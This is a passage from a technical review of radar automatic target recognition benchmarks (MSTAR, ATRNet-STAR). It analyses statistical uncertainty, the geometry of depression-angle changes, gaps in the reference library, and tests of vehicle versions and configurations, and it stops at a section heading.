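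The standard error of 0.18 points is too small, because the chips are not independent. Each image combines echoes from about 3° of viewing directions, which is more than the average step between neighbouring chips, so neighbours partly overlap. A program that fails on one is therefore more likely to fail on the next. Statisticians usually correct for this by multiplying the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of chips in a group of neighbours and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Nobody knows the right values for MSTAR in general, and ρ will differ from program to program. For illustration, groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 give a factor of 3, which raises the standard error to 0.30 points and makes the 3,203 chips equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones.

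The formula also leaves out variation between vehicles. More chips of the only T-62 would shrink the calculated error without adding information about other T-62s.

Scores also vary with training. Shaya's result of 99.1% has a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three training runs, each from a different random start and scored on the same test. That figure excludes sampling error, so it is only part of the uncertainty. Scores can change quickly within a single run too. Ramirez and colleagues saw theirs rise from 92.6% to 98.2% within 100 training steps.

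Researchers can benefit from these swings by checking the test set repeatedly and publishing the best result. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a model picked this way often does worse on new data. Shaya instead set aside a tenth of the training chips to decide when to stop training, and used each test set once. But even careful researchers work with a test set whose images and answers have been public for more than 25 years. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf object that developers can tune their methods to it, and propose a fixed benchmark with secret labels. MSTAR's own evaluators considered this problem early. Ross and Mossing list a more mature understanding of independence in evaluation among the program's gains by 1999, although the public test lacks much of that independence.

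### What a score of 99% establishes

A program that scores 99% can tell 10 or 14 particular vehicles apart in new images taken from all around each vehicle. This is not trivial, since a small convolutional network that Shaya trained from scratch scored only 80.6%. The test is therefore still useful for finding poorly designed or poorly trained programs, even though it cannot rank the good ones.

Shaya trained and tested a network on chips with the vehicle removed, and it still scored 73%. The score therefore does not establish that the program uses the vehicle itself to identify it.

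The standard test also doesn't show that the program recognises vehicle types, because eight of the ten types are represented by only one vehicle each. Using all serial numbers helps a little with the BMP-2 and the T-72, because the program can no longer identify the whole type by a peculiarity of one vehicle. But it can still learn each type's three vehicles separately, as all of them are in the training set. To find out whether the program would recognise another T-72, a tester has to keep at least one T-72 out of training.

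The standard test also changes the depression angle by only 2°. Two programs that both reach 99% at 15° may differ widely at 30° or 45°, and their standard scores can't be used to predict which will do better.

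## How much does a change in depression angle cost?

On the usual MSTAR test, raising the depression angle from 17° to 30° lowers a typical program's accuracy very little, while raising it to 45° lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. In both cases the program chooses among only three vehicles. With 40 vehicles, a change of 15° is enough to make a modern network misclassify roughly four chips in ten.

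### What the angle changes in the image

Layover, the shift of tall objects towards the radar, also affects the raised parts of a vehicle, and its size depends on the depression angle. If the radar is far away compared with the size of the vehicle, its lines of sight are practically parallel. At depression angle θ, a point that lies x metres beyond a reference point on the ground and h metres above it is at the distance

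r = r₀ + x cos θ − h sin θ

where r₀ is the distance to the reference point. A raised point is therefore h sin θ closer to the radar than the ground directly below it, and an image in slant range (distance along the line of sight) shows it shifted towards the radar by that amount. A horizontal length x pointing away from the radar shrinks to x cos θ. The line of sight that just clears the raised point meets flat ground h/tan θ further on, and the ground in between is in shadow. *SynSAR* (2026), which describes a simulator of radar scenes, traces these effects to the same two causes: projection onto slant range and blocked lines of sight.

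The table shows this calculation for a point 2.2 m above the ground, about the height of a T-72, and for a 7 m hull pointing at the radar.

| Depression angle | Shift towards the radar | Change in shift from 17° | Shadow length | Apparent hull length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.57 m | 0.07 m | 8.2 m | 6.8 m |
| 17° | 0.64 m | – | 7.2 m | 6.7 m |
| 30° | 1.10 m | 0.46 m | 3.8 m | 6.1 m |
| 45° | 1.56 m | 0.91 m | 2.2 m | 4.9 m |

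An MSTAR resolution cell measures 0.3 m. Changing the depression angle from 17° to 15° moves the top of the tank by a quarter of a cell, which helps explain why the standard test is so easy. Changing it from 17° to 30° moves the top by one and a half cells and shortens the shadow by nearly half. At 45°, the top moves by three cells and the shadow loses more than two thirds of its length.

When the depression angle changes, parts of the vehicle at different heights move by different amounts in the image, and some of the brightest parts do not move at all. According to *SynSAR*, an echo that bounces several times appears at half its total path length. For a wave that bounces off the vertical side of a hull and then off the ground, half the path equals the distance to the line where the side meets the ground, whatever the depression angle. That bright line stays in place while the edge of a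 roof hatch slides towards the radar. The pattern of bright points therefore changes shape instead of shifting by three cells as a whole, so training a program on shifted copies of the chips is not enough.

The points also change in strength. Suppose a box with a vertical face stands at the back of a horizontal ledge 0.5 m deep. At depression angle θ, a wave that strikes the face at height z above the ledge bounces down to the level of the ledge at a distance z/tan θ in front of the face. It hits the ledge and returns to the radar only if z is less than 0.5 tan θ. The part of the face that produces a double bounce therefore grows from the lowest 15 cm at 17° to the lowest 50 cm at 45°. Because the radar views the face at a slant, the amplitude of the echo grows by a smaller factor, about 2.4. A corner that was faint in every training chip can therefore be one of the brightest points in a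 test chip.

Flat surfaces are even more sensitive. A plate one metre tall gives a strong echo when it directly faces the radar, but at a wavelength of 3 cm, the sinc factor in the scattering-centre model falls to zero if the angle changes by 0.9°. Zhou and colleagues warn that relatively small changes in depression or azimuth angle may change which scattering centres dominate. Scores near 99% on the standard test suggest that a 2° change in depression angle rarely alters enough of the vehicle's echo to affect recognition.

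### The usual MSTAR tests

Only four of the ten vehicle types in the public release have chips at 30° and 45°, so no test of a large angle change can include the other six. Two versions of the test are common, under names that vary from paper to paper. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, list the chips for both:

- **Three vehicles.** The program trains on 896 chips of the 2S1, the BRDM-2 and the ZSU-23/4 at 17°. The test has 863 chips of the same vehicles at 30° and 909 at 45°. Some researchers also include the chips at 15°.
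- **Four vehicles.** The T-72 with serial number A64 joins the other three. The program trains on 1,195 chips at 17° and the test has 1,151 at 30°. There is no test at 45°, although the public release contains images of this T-72 at that angle.

The three-vehicle test was the most common extended test in the literature that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf surveyed in 2020. They give an average accuracy of 98.15% at 30° and 76.32% at 45°. The results listed in the survey average somewhat lower, at 96.4% and 73.2% across 18 methods. In both sets of averages, accuracy falls by more than 20 points between the two angles.

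At 45°, 15 of the 18 methods have accuracies between 69% and 78%, though the full range is 36% to 92%. With 909 test chips, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points even if the chips are independent, so much of the ranking among those 15 could be due to chance.

A method's score at 30° is a poor predictor of its score at 45°. The survey authors' own method scored highest at 30°, with 99.6%, but only 70.9% at 45°. Another method was second to last at 30°, with 91.3%, but third at 45°, with 77.8%. As with the standard test, most methods score so close to 100% at 30° that the test hardly separates them.

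Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf think sparse representation methods suit this test because they smooth out local changes in brightness, while methods that rely on scattering centres should do worse because the centres themselves change. This is plausible given the geometry, but the listed results support it only weakly. The one listed method from the survey's scattering-centre group scored 72.1% at 45°, only about two points below the median. The comparison also included only one convolutional network, the type of method that led the standard test.

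### How a short list of vehicles flatters the score

A program that guesses among three vehicles is right 33% of the time. The method that scored 36% at 45° was therefore barely better than guessing. A simple correction assumes that a program recognises a share q of the chips and guesses on the rest, with k vehicles to choose from:

p = q + (1 − q)/k

For the survey's average of 76.3% with k = 3, this gives q = 64%. The same program choosing among ten vehicles would score about 68%.

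Even this correction is probably too favorable, because a longer list also adds vehicles that look alike. The three-vehicle test contains a self-propelled gun, a wheeled scout car and an anti-aircraft gun with a radar dish. It leaves out the BMP-2 and the T-72, which account for many of the errors on the standard test. A program trained for this test is not trained on the other seven types, so it cannot mistake a 2S1 for a T-62.

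In experiments by Fu and colleagues, cutting the list from ten vehicles to four more than made up for a 13° change in depression angle. They were studying training with faulty labels, so they deliberately mislabeled a share of the training chips. With 20% of the labels wrong, an ordinary network scored 86.4% on the ten-vehicle standard test but 91.4% on the four-vehicle test at 30°. Their own method, which tries to find and correct the wrong labels, reached 99.74% on the four-vehicle test, or about three errors in 1,151 chips.

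In *Physics Inspired Hybrid Attention for SAR Target Recognition*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained one network on ten vehicle types at 17° and ran it on several tests, instead of following the usual practice of training a separate program for each extended test. One of these tests mixes chips of the 2S1, the BRDM-2 and the ZSU-23/4 at 15°, 30° and 45°. The network can still answer with any of the ten types, so it doesn't have the advantage of choosing from a short list. Their best design scored 98.2% on the ten vehicles at 15° and 66.1% on the mixed-angle test.

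About 27% of the chips in the mixed test are at 15°. If the network was right on 98% of those, it was right on about 54% of the chips at 30° and 45°. The corresponding average from the 2020 survey, with three possible answers, is 87%.

The longer list may not explain all of this difference. Huang and colleagues' counts of BRDM-2 and ZSU-23/4 chips at the steep angles match the Air Force counts only if they include 490 chips of vehicles with articulated parts, so the test apparently changes more than the angle. But even if the network misclassified all of those, it would have classified only about 70% of the other steep-angle chips correctly, still well below 87%. The training also differed from that of many surveyed methods, since the researchers started from random weights and used no altered copies of the chips.

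Later results on the same mixed test confirm that a standard score is a poor guide to performance at a new angle. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) compares a new network with many existing ones. When trained on half of the 17° chips, the new network and EfficientNet, a network designed for photographs, scored 97.8% and 97.7% at 15°. On the mixed-angle test they scored 71.0% and 47.2%. GhostNetV3, another network for photographs, fell from 92.7% to 30.6% when trained on 90% of the chips. By the same calculation as before, it identified only about 8% of the steep chips correctly, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten vehicles.

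The new network receives the depression angle as an extra input, but all the training chips in this protocol are at 17°, so the network has little chance to learn what other values mean. In the published ablation, which adds the parts of the design one at a time, the angle input raised accuracy by 0.4 points. The final score in that ablation is the one for the 15° test with a tenth of the training chips, so the gain is not evidence that the input helps at 30° or 45°.

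### Training at 15° with 40 vehicles

ATRNet-STAR allows a much fuller test because all 40 of its vehicle types appear at all four depression angles. Liu and colleagues trained networks on the 15° images (24,361 in the ground-range version) and tested them on the 73,014 images at 30°, 45° and 60°. Random guessing among the 40 types would be correct 2.5% of the time.

| Network | Input | 30° | 45° | 60° |
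|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | magnitude | 63.2% | 45.1% | 21.3% |
| SARATR-X | magnitude | 58.1% | 41.2% | 20.5% |
| ResNet34 | magnitude | 55.9% | 38.3% | 17.4% |
| ViT | magnitude | 43.7% | 31.0% | 16.7% |
| LDSF | magnitude and phase | 46.5% | 25.9% | 12.7% |
| MS-CVNet | magnitude and phase | 39.2% | 19.2% | 8.1% |

ConvNeXt was the most accurate of the ten networks at every angle. At 60° its accuracy was 21.3%, more than eight times chance, so it still extracts some information about the vehicle. The same type of network scored 96.0% when the training images covered all four angles.

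The result at 30° is far below the 98% that was typical on MSTAR for a change of about the same size. Guessing explains little of this gap, since the correction formula turns 98.15% among three vehicles into a recognised share of 97%, and 63.2% among 40 into 62%. Other likely reasons include the many similar civilian vehicles, the cluttered scenes and the finer resolution. The magnitude images are in ground range, so the height shift is divided by cos θ and becomes h tan θ. For a roof at 2.2 m, it grows from 0.6 m at 15° to 1.3 m at 30°. This moves the roof by about five cells of 0.12 to 0.15 m, compared with one and a half cells on MSTAR. Finer resolution therefore makes the same change of angle more disruptive to a program that matches fine detail, although it also reveals small differences between vehicles.

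Networks that use phase did worse than their other results would suggest. LDSF beat ViT by 12 points when training covered all four angles, yet ViT was ahead at 45° and 60°. Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to phase being sensitive to the viewing angle, and the distance formula supports this. At a wavelength of 3 cm, an extra 1.5 cm of distance shifts the phase of the returning wave by a full cycle, because the wave travels the distance twice. If two points differ in height by one metre, changing the depression angle by less than 1° is enough to shift their relative phase by a full cycle. What a network learns about the relative phases of such points at 15° is therefore useless at 30°. Liu and colleagues add that processing had also improved the visual quality of the magnitude images, so phase may not be the only cause. Huang and colleagues found no such weakness on MSTAR,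 where a related network that uses phase scored 66.8% on their mixed-angle test, slightly more than their own network.

Liu and colleagues also tested detectors, which have the even harder task of drawing a box around each vehicle as well as identifying it. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which combines missed vehicles and false alarms into one number. A box counts as correctly placed if it overlaps the true one enough. The detector based on SARATR-X scored 55.4% at 30°, 35.0% at 45° and 9.9% at 60°, and was the best of the six tested at 45° and 60°.

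These losses come from more than the change in the vehicle's own echo. The drone flew at 120 or 150 m for the 15° images and at 300 to 400 m for the others, so each angle comes from separate flights. Buildings and trees also hide or overlap different parts of the scene when the radar looks down more steeply. The test measures the combined effect of these changes, which is closer to what a user would experience but less useful for working out the cause.

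### The angle gap with a fixed amount of training data

The official ATRNet-STAR test always uses training images taken at 15°. The steepest test angle, 60°, is also the furthest from 15°, so the results cannot separate the effect of the size of the change from the difficulty of the test angle. Adding a second training angle would normally add training images too, which would also confound the comparison. In November 2026 Shaya published an experiment that avoids both problems.

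Four angles can form 14 training sets that contain at least one angle and leave at least one out. Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small on each set, always with 230 chips per vehicle type divided equally among the angles in the set. Shaya used 230 because the smallest group in the data has 236 chips. As on MSTAR, Shaya kept a tenth of the training chips for validation and used three random starts. Shaya then tested each network on the official test chips at every angle missing from its training set. The results varied by 0.7 points on average between starts.

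The results for training at a single angle are below. The figures in italics are validation accuracies at the training angle itself.

| Training angle | Test at 15° | Test at 30° | Test at 45° | Test at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | *88.0%* | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | *87.8%* | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | *89.2%* | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | *82.8%* |

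Shaya sorts all the results, including those for two and three training angles, by the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. Mean accuracy is 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Each 15° beyond the first lowers mean accuracy by 13 to 18 points. The first 15° lowers it far more, since accuracy is 83% to 89% when a single training angle is also the test angle.

The gap is a useful rule of thumb, but results vary widely even when the gap is the same. At a gap of 15°, they range from 37% to 73%. A network trained at 45° does better at 15° (47.4%) than at 60° (41.6%), although the gap to 15° is twice as large. Moving between the middle angles, 30° and 45°, is easiest, with results of 71% to 72% in both directions.

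On flat ground, shadow length changes fastest at shallow angles, although Shaya suggests, without testing it, that shadows, height shifts and dominant scatterers all change fastest at steep ones. The shadow of a 2.2 m high vehicle shortens by 4.4 m between 15° and 30° but by only 0.9 m between 45° and 60°. The height shift in ground range does change faster at steep angles, by 0.7 m between 15° and 30°, 0.9 m between 30° and 45°, and 1.6 m between 45° and 60°. It also changes by 1.6 m between 15° and 45°, and accuracy averaged over both directions is nearly the same for that pair (44%) as for 45° and 60° (46%). The height shift may therefore be a better guide to the loss of accuracy than the angle gap. It cannot fully explain the loss, because accuracy is about 15 points lower for 15° and 30° than for 30° and 45°, even though the height shift changes less. The large change in shadow length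 could account for that difference, but six pairs of angles are too few to be sure.

The direction of the change matters too. For each of the six pairs of angles, training at the steeper angle and testing at the shallower one gave better results than the reverse. The advantage is under one point between 30° and 45° but more than eight between 45° and 60°. Part of the reason may be that images at 60° are harder to recognise even for a network trained on them. With its bandwidth of 1,200 MHz, the radar can separate points 0.125 m apart along the line of sight, or 0.13 m apart on the ground at 15° but 0.25 m at 60°. A difference in difficulty does not explain why training at 45° and testing at 15° beats the reverse by six points, since networks trained and validated at either angle score about the same.

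### Whether more training angles help

With the number of chips fixed, adding training angles did not improve accuracy at a given gap. At a 15° gap, mean accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. For a test at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0%, and adding 60° gave 71.3%. Adding 15° instead reduced accuracy to 63.9%, because half the chips then came from a less useful angle.

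For a system that has to work at any of the four angles, training on a mix of angles is still better than training on one, even when the total number of chips is fixed. The networks trained at 30° and 60° had half as many chips at 30° as the network trained there alone, yet they did just as well at 45° because the 60° chips made up for the missing half. More importantly, spreading the chips across several angles reduces the gaps between training and test angles. Averaging each network's accuracy over all four angles, with the validation figure standing in at the training angles, gives 62.5% for the best single angle (45°), 69.8% for the best pair (30° and 60°) and 71.6% for the best three (15°, 45° and 60°). This is only a rough comparison, since the validation chips also helped to decide when training stopped.

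Shaya acknowledges that more training images might change the result. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt at 15° on nearly three times as many images as Shaya used. On the official test, it scored 63.2% at 30°, compared with 54.6% for Shaya's network. At 45° its lead shrank to four points, and at 60° Shaya's network was slightly ahead, with 22.4% against 21.3%. The two experiments differ in other ways, including training method and test images, but the comparison suggests that extra images from one angle help mainly at nearby angles.

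The experiment also used only one network design, one training method, and magnitude images. ATRNet-STAR has no angles between its 15° steps, so it cannot show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly within the first 15°. The networks also received whole chips, and Shaya's other experiments show that many of these vehicles can be identified from the background alone. Some of the accuracy lost at a new angle may therefore come from changes in how the background looks. An angle test on chips with the background removed could measure this.

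### When the reference library has gaps

In the experiments so far, either every vehicle on the list had training images at the test angle or none did. A real reference library, the known images a recognition system relies on, is more likely to cover most vehicles at most angles, with a few gaps. Shaya simulated this with three pairs of angles.

For each pair, call the angles A and B. Shaya divided the 40 vehicle types into four groups of ten and made one group at a time the missing vehicles:

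1. The ten missing vehicles have 230 training chips each, all at angle A.
2. The other 30 have 115 chips at A and 115 at B, so every vehicle has the same total.
3. The network trains on all 40 and is then tested at B.
4. The procedure repeats until each group has been the missing one.

The pooled result for the missing vehicles is then comparable with the earlier experiment, in which no vehicle had chips at B.

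| Angle A → angle B | Accuracy when no vehicle has chips at B | Accuracy on the missing vehicles | Accuracy on the other vehicles | Missing vehicles' chips named as one of the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

The partial library does little harm at a gap of 15°, but at 45° it cuts accuracy on the missing vehicles from 22.4% to 9.0%. These vehicles have as many training chips as before, so the drop comes from the additional images of other vehicles. The network classifies about nine of every 100 chips of missing vehicles correctly and assigns about 90 to one of the 30 vehicles it was trained on at 60°. Random guessing would assign 75 to those 30 vehicles. The network mistakes only one or two for another missing vehicle.

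The cause is probably that the training set has no chips of the missing vehicles at angle B. Training rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability, so it also rewards ruling out those vehicles whenever a chip has the general look of angle B. This rule is always right within the training set. The wider the angle gap, the less a vehicle resembles its training images, and the more the network's answer depends on the rule.

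The public MSTAR release is itself a partial library, since it includes only four of its ten vehicle types at the steeper angles. Shaya's results suggest that a program trained on the whole release might label a D7 bulldozer seen from 45° as one of those four. Nobody can check this with the public images, because they include no D7 at that angle.

The accuracy lost to a gap in the library also depends on which vehicles are missing. Across runs, accuracy on the missing vehicles ranged from 18.5% to 40.5% for the change from 15° to 45°, and from 2.7% to 13.1% for the change from 15° to 60°. Shaya tried only one division into groups and three pairs of angles, so the averages could shift with a different choice, but the drop occurred with every random start.

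A user could easily overlook the problem because the network performs well at angle B on the vehicles the library covers. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident identifications, but the experiment recorded which vehicle the network named, and the published results include no confidence scores. The network had to choose one of the 40 types, so a system that can reject a chip might catch some of these errors.

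A radar operator knows the depression angle of every image, so Shaya proposes that the system compare it with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and pass the image to an analyst if the difference is large. If the system checks only the vehicle named by the network, it will miss most of these errors, because the library usually has images of that vehicle at the right angle. But if it checks every vehicle on the list, one vehicle without images near a given angle is enough to send every image at that angle to an analyst. A compromise would be to show the network's answer with a list of the vehicles that the library lacks near that angle.

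## What happens when the vehicle is a different version or carries different equipment?

On the usual MSTAR tests, a good network trained on one T-72 recognises about 97% of the images of other T-72s, including other versions and tanks with extra equipment. However, these tests are easy because the program chooses among only four types, the T-72 is the only tank among them, and one of the two tests contains only T-72s. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) tested a network on ten types. Its accuracy on the T-72 fell from 93% to 72% when the test used a different T-72 from the one in training.

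### How the radar image changes

Two vehicles of the same build differ only in details, such as a dent, a bent bracket or how the crew has stowed its tools, but even these can change the radar image. Echoes from the same resolution cell interfere, so moving one part 7.5 mm away from the radar, which lengthens its echo's path by half a wavelength, can turn a bright pixel dark. The vehicle's outline, its shadow and the long edges of the hull hardly change.

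A version variant has larger differences. The Air Force table of Wise and colleagues lists three tanks simply as T-72s and others as models M, M1, AV, B and BE. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes versions as similar in overall structure but different in local details. The hull therefore produces much the same radar image, while bright points on the turret and deck may move, appear or vanish.

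The effect of a configuration change depends on the equipment. Fuel barrels lie across the rear of a T-72 and reflect most strongly when the radar is directly behind the tank. In the scattering-centre model, the reflection from a 0.9 m barrel first falls to zero about 1° to either side, so only a few chips show it at full strength. From other directions, the barrels add weaker points and make the tank appear about two resolution cells longer. Reactive armour covers smooth plate with small blocks whose edges and corners reflect some of the wave back to the radar. Removing the side skirts exposes the wheels.

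### The usual protocol

Chen and colleagues' 2016 paper on the all-convolutional network made two variant tests common. Both tests use the same training set of 996 chips, taken at 17°, which show one BMP-2 (serial number 9563), one BRDM-2, one BTR-70 and one T-72 (serial number 132). The test chips show other BMP-2s and T-72s at 15° and 17°. The table combines the serial numbers that Li and colleagues list with the Air Force's description of each vehicle.

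| Test | Vehicles | Air Force description | Site | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | T-72 S7 | nominal | Alabama | 419 |
| Configuration | T-72 A64 | version | Florida | 573 |
| Configuration | T-72 A62, A63 | version, fuel barrels | Florida | 1,146 |
| Configuration | T-72 A32 | version, fuel barrels, reactive armour | Florida | 572 |
| Version | BMP-2 9566, C21 | nominal | Alabama | 857 |
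| Version | T-72 812 | fuel barrels | Alabama | 426 |
| Version | T-72 A05, A07, A10 | version | Florida | 1,713 |
| Version | T-72 A04 | version, fuel barrels | Florida | 573 |

The names of the tests do not match their contents. According to the Air Force, only one of these tanks, 812, differs from the nominal T-72 in equipment alone, and it is in the version test, not the configuration test. So a gap between the two scores does not show whether a new version or new equipment is harder to recognise.

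Chen and colleagues reported nearly 99% accuracy on each test. Li and colleagues later retrained Chen's network and compared it with five others, averaging five runs for each.

| Network | Standard test, ten types | Four types at 30° | Configuration test | Version test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network of Chen and colleagues | 98.1% | 89.5% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| ECCNet | 98.7% | 94.1% | 97.3% | 93.6% |
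| HDANet, Li and colleagues' own design | 99.6% | 96.3% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Average of all six | 98.2% | 92.1% | 97.2% | 96.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that configuration has little effect on neural networks at a resolution of 0.3 m. The scores are compatible with this conclusion but are weaker evidence for it than they appear.

### A test with only one right answer

All 2,710 chips in the configuration test show a T-72, so the test's accuracy is the recall for that one type, or the share of T-72 chips that the program names correctly. It does not measure how often the program mistakes other vehicles for a T-72.

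The table shows the results for a program that ignores the image and always outputs "T-72". It covers the configuration test and the standard 15° chips of the other three training vehicles, which the configuration test does not include.

| True type | Named BMP-2 | Named BRDM-2 | Named BTR-70 | Named T-72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 (configuration test) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,710 |
| BMP-2 (not in the test) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 195 |
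| BRDM-2 (not in the test) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 274 |
| BTR-70 (not in the test) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 196 |

The program scores 100% on the configuration test, higher than any of the six networks. Its average recall over the four types is 25%, the same as guessing. A real network is unlikely to be this extreme, but any change in training that makes it favour "T-72" will raise its score on the configuration test.

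Methods that predate neural networks also had this problem. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) gives results for earlier methods on a similar test, again with four possible answers and T-72s in the test set. The EMACH correlation filter, which works much like a template, recognised between 70% and 83% of the image chips of each tank.

The version test is somewhat better because it also contains BMP-2s. But 76% of its chips show T-72s, so the program that always answers "T-72" scores 76%. The test contains no BRDM-2s or BTR-70s, so those two answers are always wrong.

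In 2025 Fu and colleagues ran the version test after deliberately mislabelling 30% of the training chips. An ordinary network scored 58.2%, well below the constant answer, and their method scored 81.6%, less than six points above it. Averaging the results for each vehicle in their confusion matrix gives a fairer comparison. Their method recognised 73% of the BMP-2 chips and 84% of the T-72 chips, an average of 79%, compared with 50% for the constant answer. These scores are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues because of the mislabelled training chips.

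Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found that another version test is the most common in the literature. Its training set contains one BMP-2, one T-72, the BTR-60 and the T-62. Its test set, at 15°, contains two other BMP-2s, two other T-72s and the same BTR-60 and T-62. The list therefore includes a second tank, and every type on it appears in the test. However, 468 of the 1,246 test chips show the same vehicles used in training, which raises the overall score.

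### Unseen vehicles on a longer list

An early experiment at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory avoided most of these problems. Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, built a template classifier for ten types, including the M1 tank. For each type, they made 72 templates from images of one vehicle, one for every 5° of azimuth. They then tested the classifier on other BMP-2s, T-72s and M2 infantry fighting vehicles. It could also answer "unknown" if no template fitted well enough. These are the results at 0.3 m resolution:

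| Test vehicles | Difference from the training vehicle | Correct | Wrong type | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two BMP-2s | minor | 502 of 511 | 4 | 5 |
| Two M2s | minor | 503 of 510 | 0 | 7 |
| One T-72 | no side skirts | 247 of 251 | 0 | 4 |
| One T-72 | fuel barrels | 216 of 255 | 0 | 39 |

The tank with fuel barrels was clearly the hardest to recognize, but the classifier never mistook it for another type. The test also included 499 chips of a HMMWV (a light utility vehicle) and an M35 truck, neither of which was on the list. The classifier rejected 438 of them and called none of the others a T-72, so its high recall for the T-72 did not come from overusing that label.

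The good results depended on resolution. The classifier recognised 96% of the chips of these six variants at 0.3 m but only 47% at 1 m. Novak and colleagues gave no scores for new images of the training vehicles at 1 m, so the drop may be due more to blurred images than to the variants. An enhanced version of the system had to recognise 20 types, and *Performance of a 20-target MSE classifier* (Novak, Owirka and Brower, 1998) compared classifiers for 10 and 20 types.

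The two T-72s in the 1997 test are almost certainly 812 and S7 from the public release. One of the tables lists 195 chips at 15° for the tank with barrels and 191 for the tank without skirts, which match the Air Force counts for 812 and S7. The Air Force lists S7 as nominal, so a tank listed as nominal can still lack a large piece of equipment.

Camus and colleagues tested Morgan's 2015 neural network on the same three T-72s. They used the standard ten-type test but kept only one BMP-2 and one T-72 in the training set. The table shows the share of T-72 chips that the network recognised, averaged over 100 training runs.

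| T-72 in training | Tested on 132 | Tested on 812 (fuel barrels) | Tested on S7 (no skirts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 93.1% | 64.8% | 65.0% |
| 812 | 72.0% | 96.1% | 72.4% |
| S7 | 70.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |

On average, recall was about 22 points lower for an unfamiliar T-72. For the BMP-2, it fell by 13 points, from 80% to 68%, although the Air Force lists all three BMP-2s as nominal.

Fuel barrels do not explain the pattern. The network trained on 132 did equally badly on the tank with barrels and the one without, and the network trained on S7 did better on the tank with barrels. In the older EMACH results, the filter recognised 83% of the chips of tank 62 and 70% of those of tank 63. If these are A62 and A63, the Air Force lists them as the same model with the same equipment. Differences between individual tanks can therefore be as large as any effect of a listed modification, and a test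 with five or seven vehicles is too small to separate the two effects.

The large losses are partly due to the network. It recognised only 80% of the chips of a BMP-2 it had trained on, and Wilmanski and colleagues had shown that the same layers could do much better with other training methods. Novak's templates also worked well with ten types, so a longer list alone does not make variants hard to recognise. Still, Camus and colleagues' list includes the T-62, and Chen's does not. Training a modern network on ten types, with only one T-72 among them, and testing it on the other T-72s would show how much of the loss remains.

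Camus and colleagues also trained networks entirely on simulated images, using one downloaded 3D model per vehicle type. The models did not match the real vehicles closely. The T-72 model, for instance, lacked the fuel barrel, and its turret and gun pointed the wrong way for some of the tanks. To make the networks rely less on such details, the team randomly varied the background, noise and resolution, and deleted half of the brightest points on the vehicle. The resulting system recognised 77% of the T-72 chips and 80% of the BMP-2 chips, more than Morgan's network managed on unfamiliar vehicles after training on real images. This does not show that simulated images are better training data, because the simulation-trained system averaged ten much larger networks, and the larger design alone had added nearly seven points to its overall accuracy.

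### Why a new angle usually costs more

Chen's tests use the same sensor for training and testing. More than half of the test chips have the same depression angle as the training chips, and the rest differ by 2°, so most of the image is unchanged. Two fuel barrels side by side cover about 12 resolution cells, compared with 276 for the hull. Raising the depression angle to 30°, by contrast, moves every raised part of the vehicle in the image and nearly halves the shadow.

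An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They used a brightness threshold to remove the background and shadow from the chips before training and testing Chen's network. Accuracy on the configuration test fell from 96.7% to 91.4%, which they attribute to losing the shadow's outline of the gun barrel. Accuracy on the 30° test rose from 89.5% to 93.6%. The shadow seems to help the network identify a modified tank seen from a familiar angle, but to cause errors when the angle changes.

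The site also changes, however. The T-72 in the training set stood in Alabama, while about 85% of the T-72 chips in each test come from Florida. The only Florida vehicle in training is the BRDM-2, so a program that relied on the ground would tend to mistake Florida T-72s for BRDM-2s. Fu and colleagues' confusion matrix shows some sign of this. Their ordinary network classified 13% of the Florida T-72 chips and 8% of the Alabama ones as BRDM-2s, and their own method did so for 4.5% and 0.5%. The Florida tanks are also different versions, so the ground may not be the cause. Both sites are flat grassland, which probably limits the effect.

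Li and colleagues suggest that the change of scene may explain why ECCNet scored almost four points lower on the version test than on the configuration test. But four of the five tanks in the configuration test also come from Florida, so the change of scene alone cannot explain the difference.

The usual ranking can also reverse when a network is poorly trained, making an unfamiliar vehicle much harder than a 13° change in angle. With 30% of the labels wrong, Fu and colleagues' ordinary network scored 58% on the version test. On the four-type test at 30°, the same kind of network scored 91% with 20% of the labels wrong and 88% with 40% wrong. The rule that variants have little effect on accuracy seems to hold only for networks trained with a good method on clean labels.

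### Modifications missing from the public data

The public release labels only two kinds of equipment, fuel barrels and reactive armour, and only on tanks. Just one T-72, A32, has reactive armour, and it also has barrels and is a different version, so a tester cannot isolate the effect of the armour. The release includes no tanks with mine ploughs or mine rollers, and no vehicles with camouflage nets or improvised armour.

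Among the other types, the BMP-2s include no listed variants, and there is only one vehicle of each remaining type, so a tester cannot compare a loaded ZIL-131 truck with an empty one, or a BTR-70 with another that carries extra equipment. Almost all MSTAR results on variants are therefore for the T-72.

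## How are moving parts and hidden parts tested?

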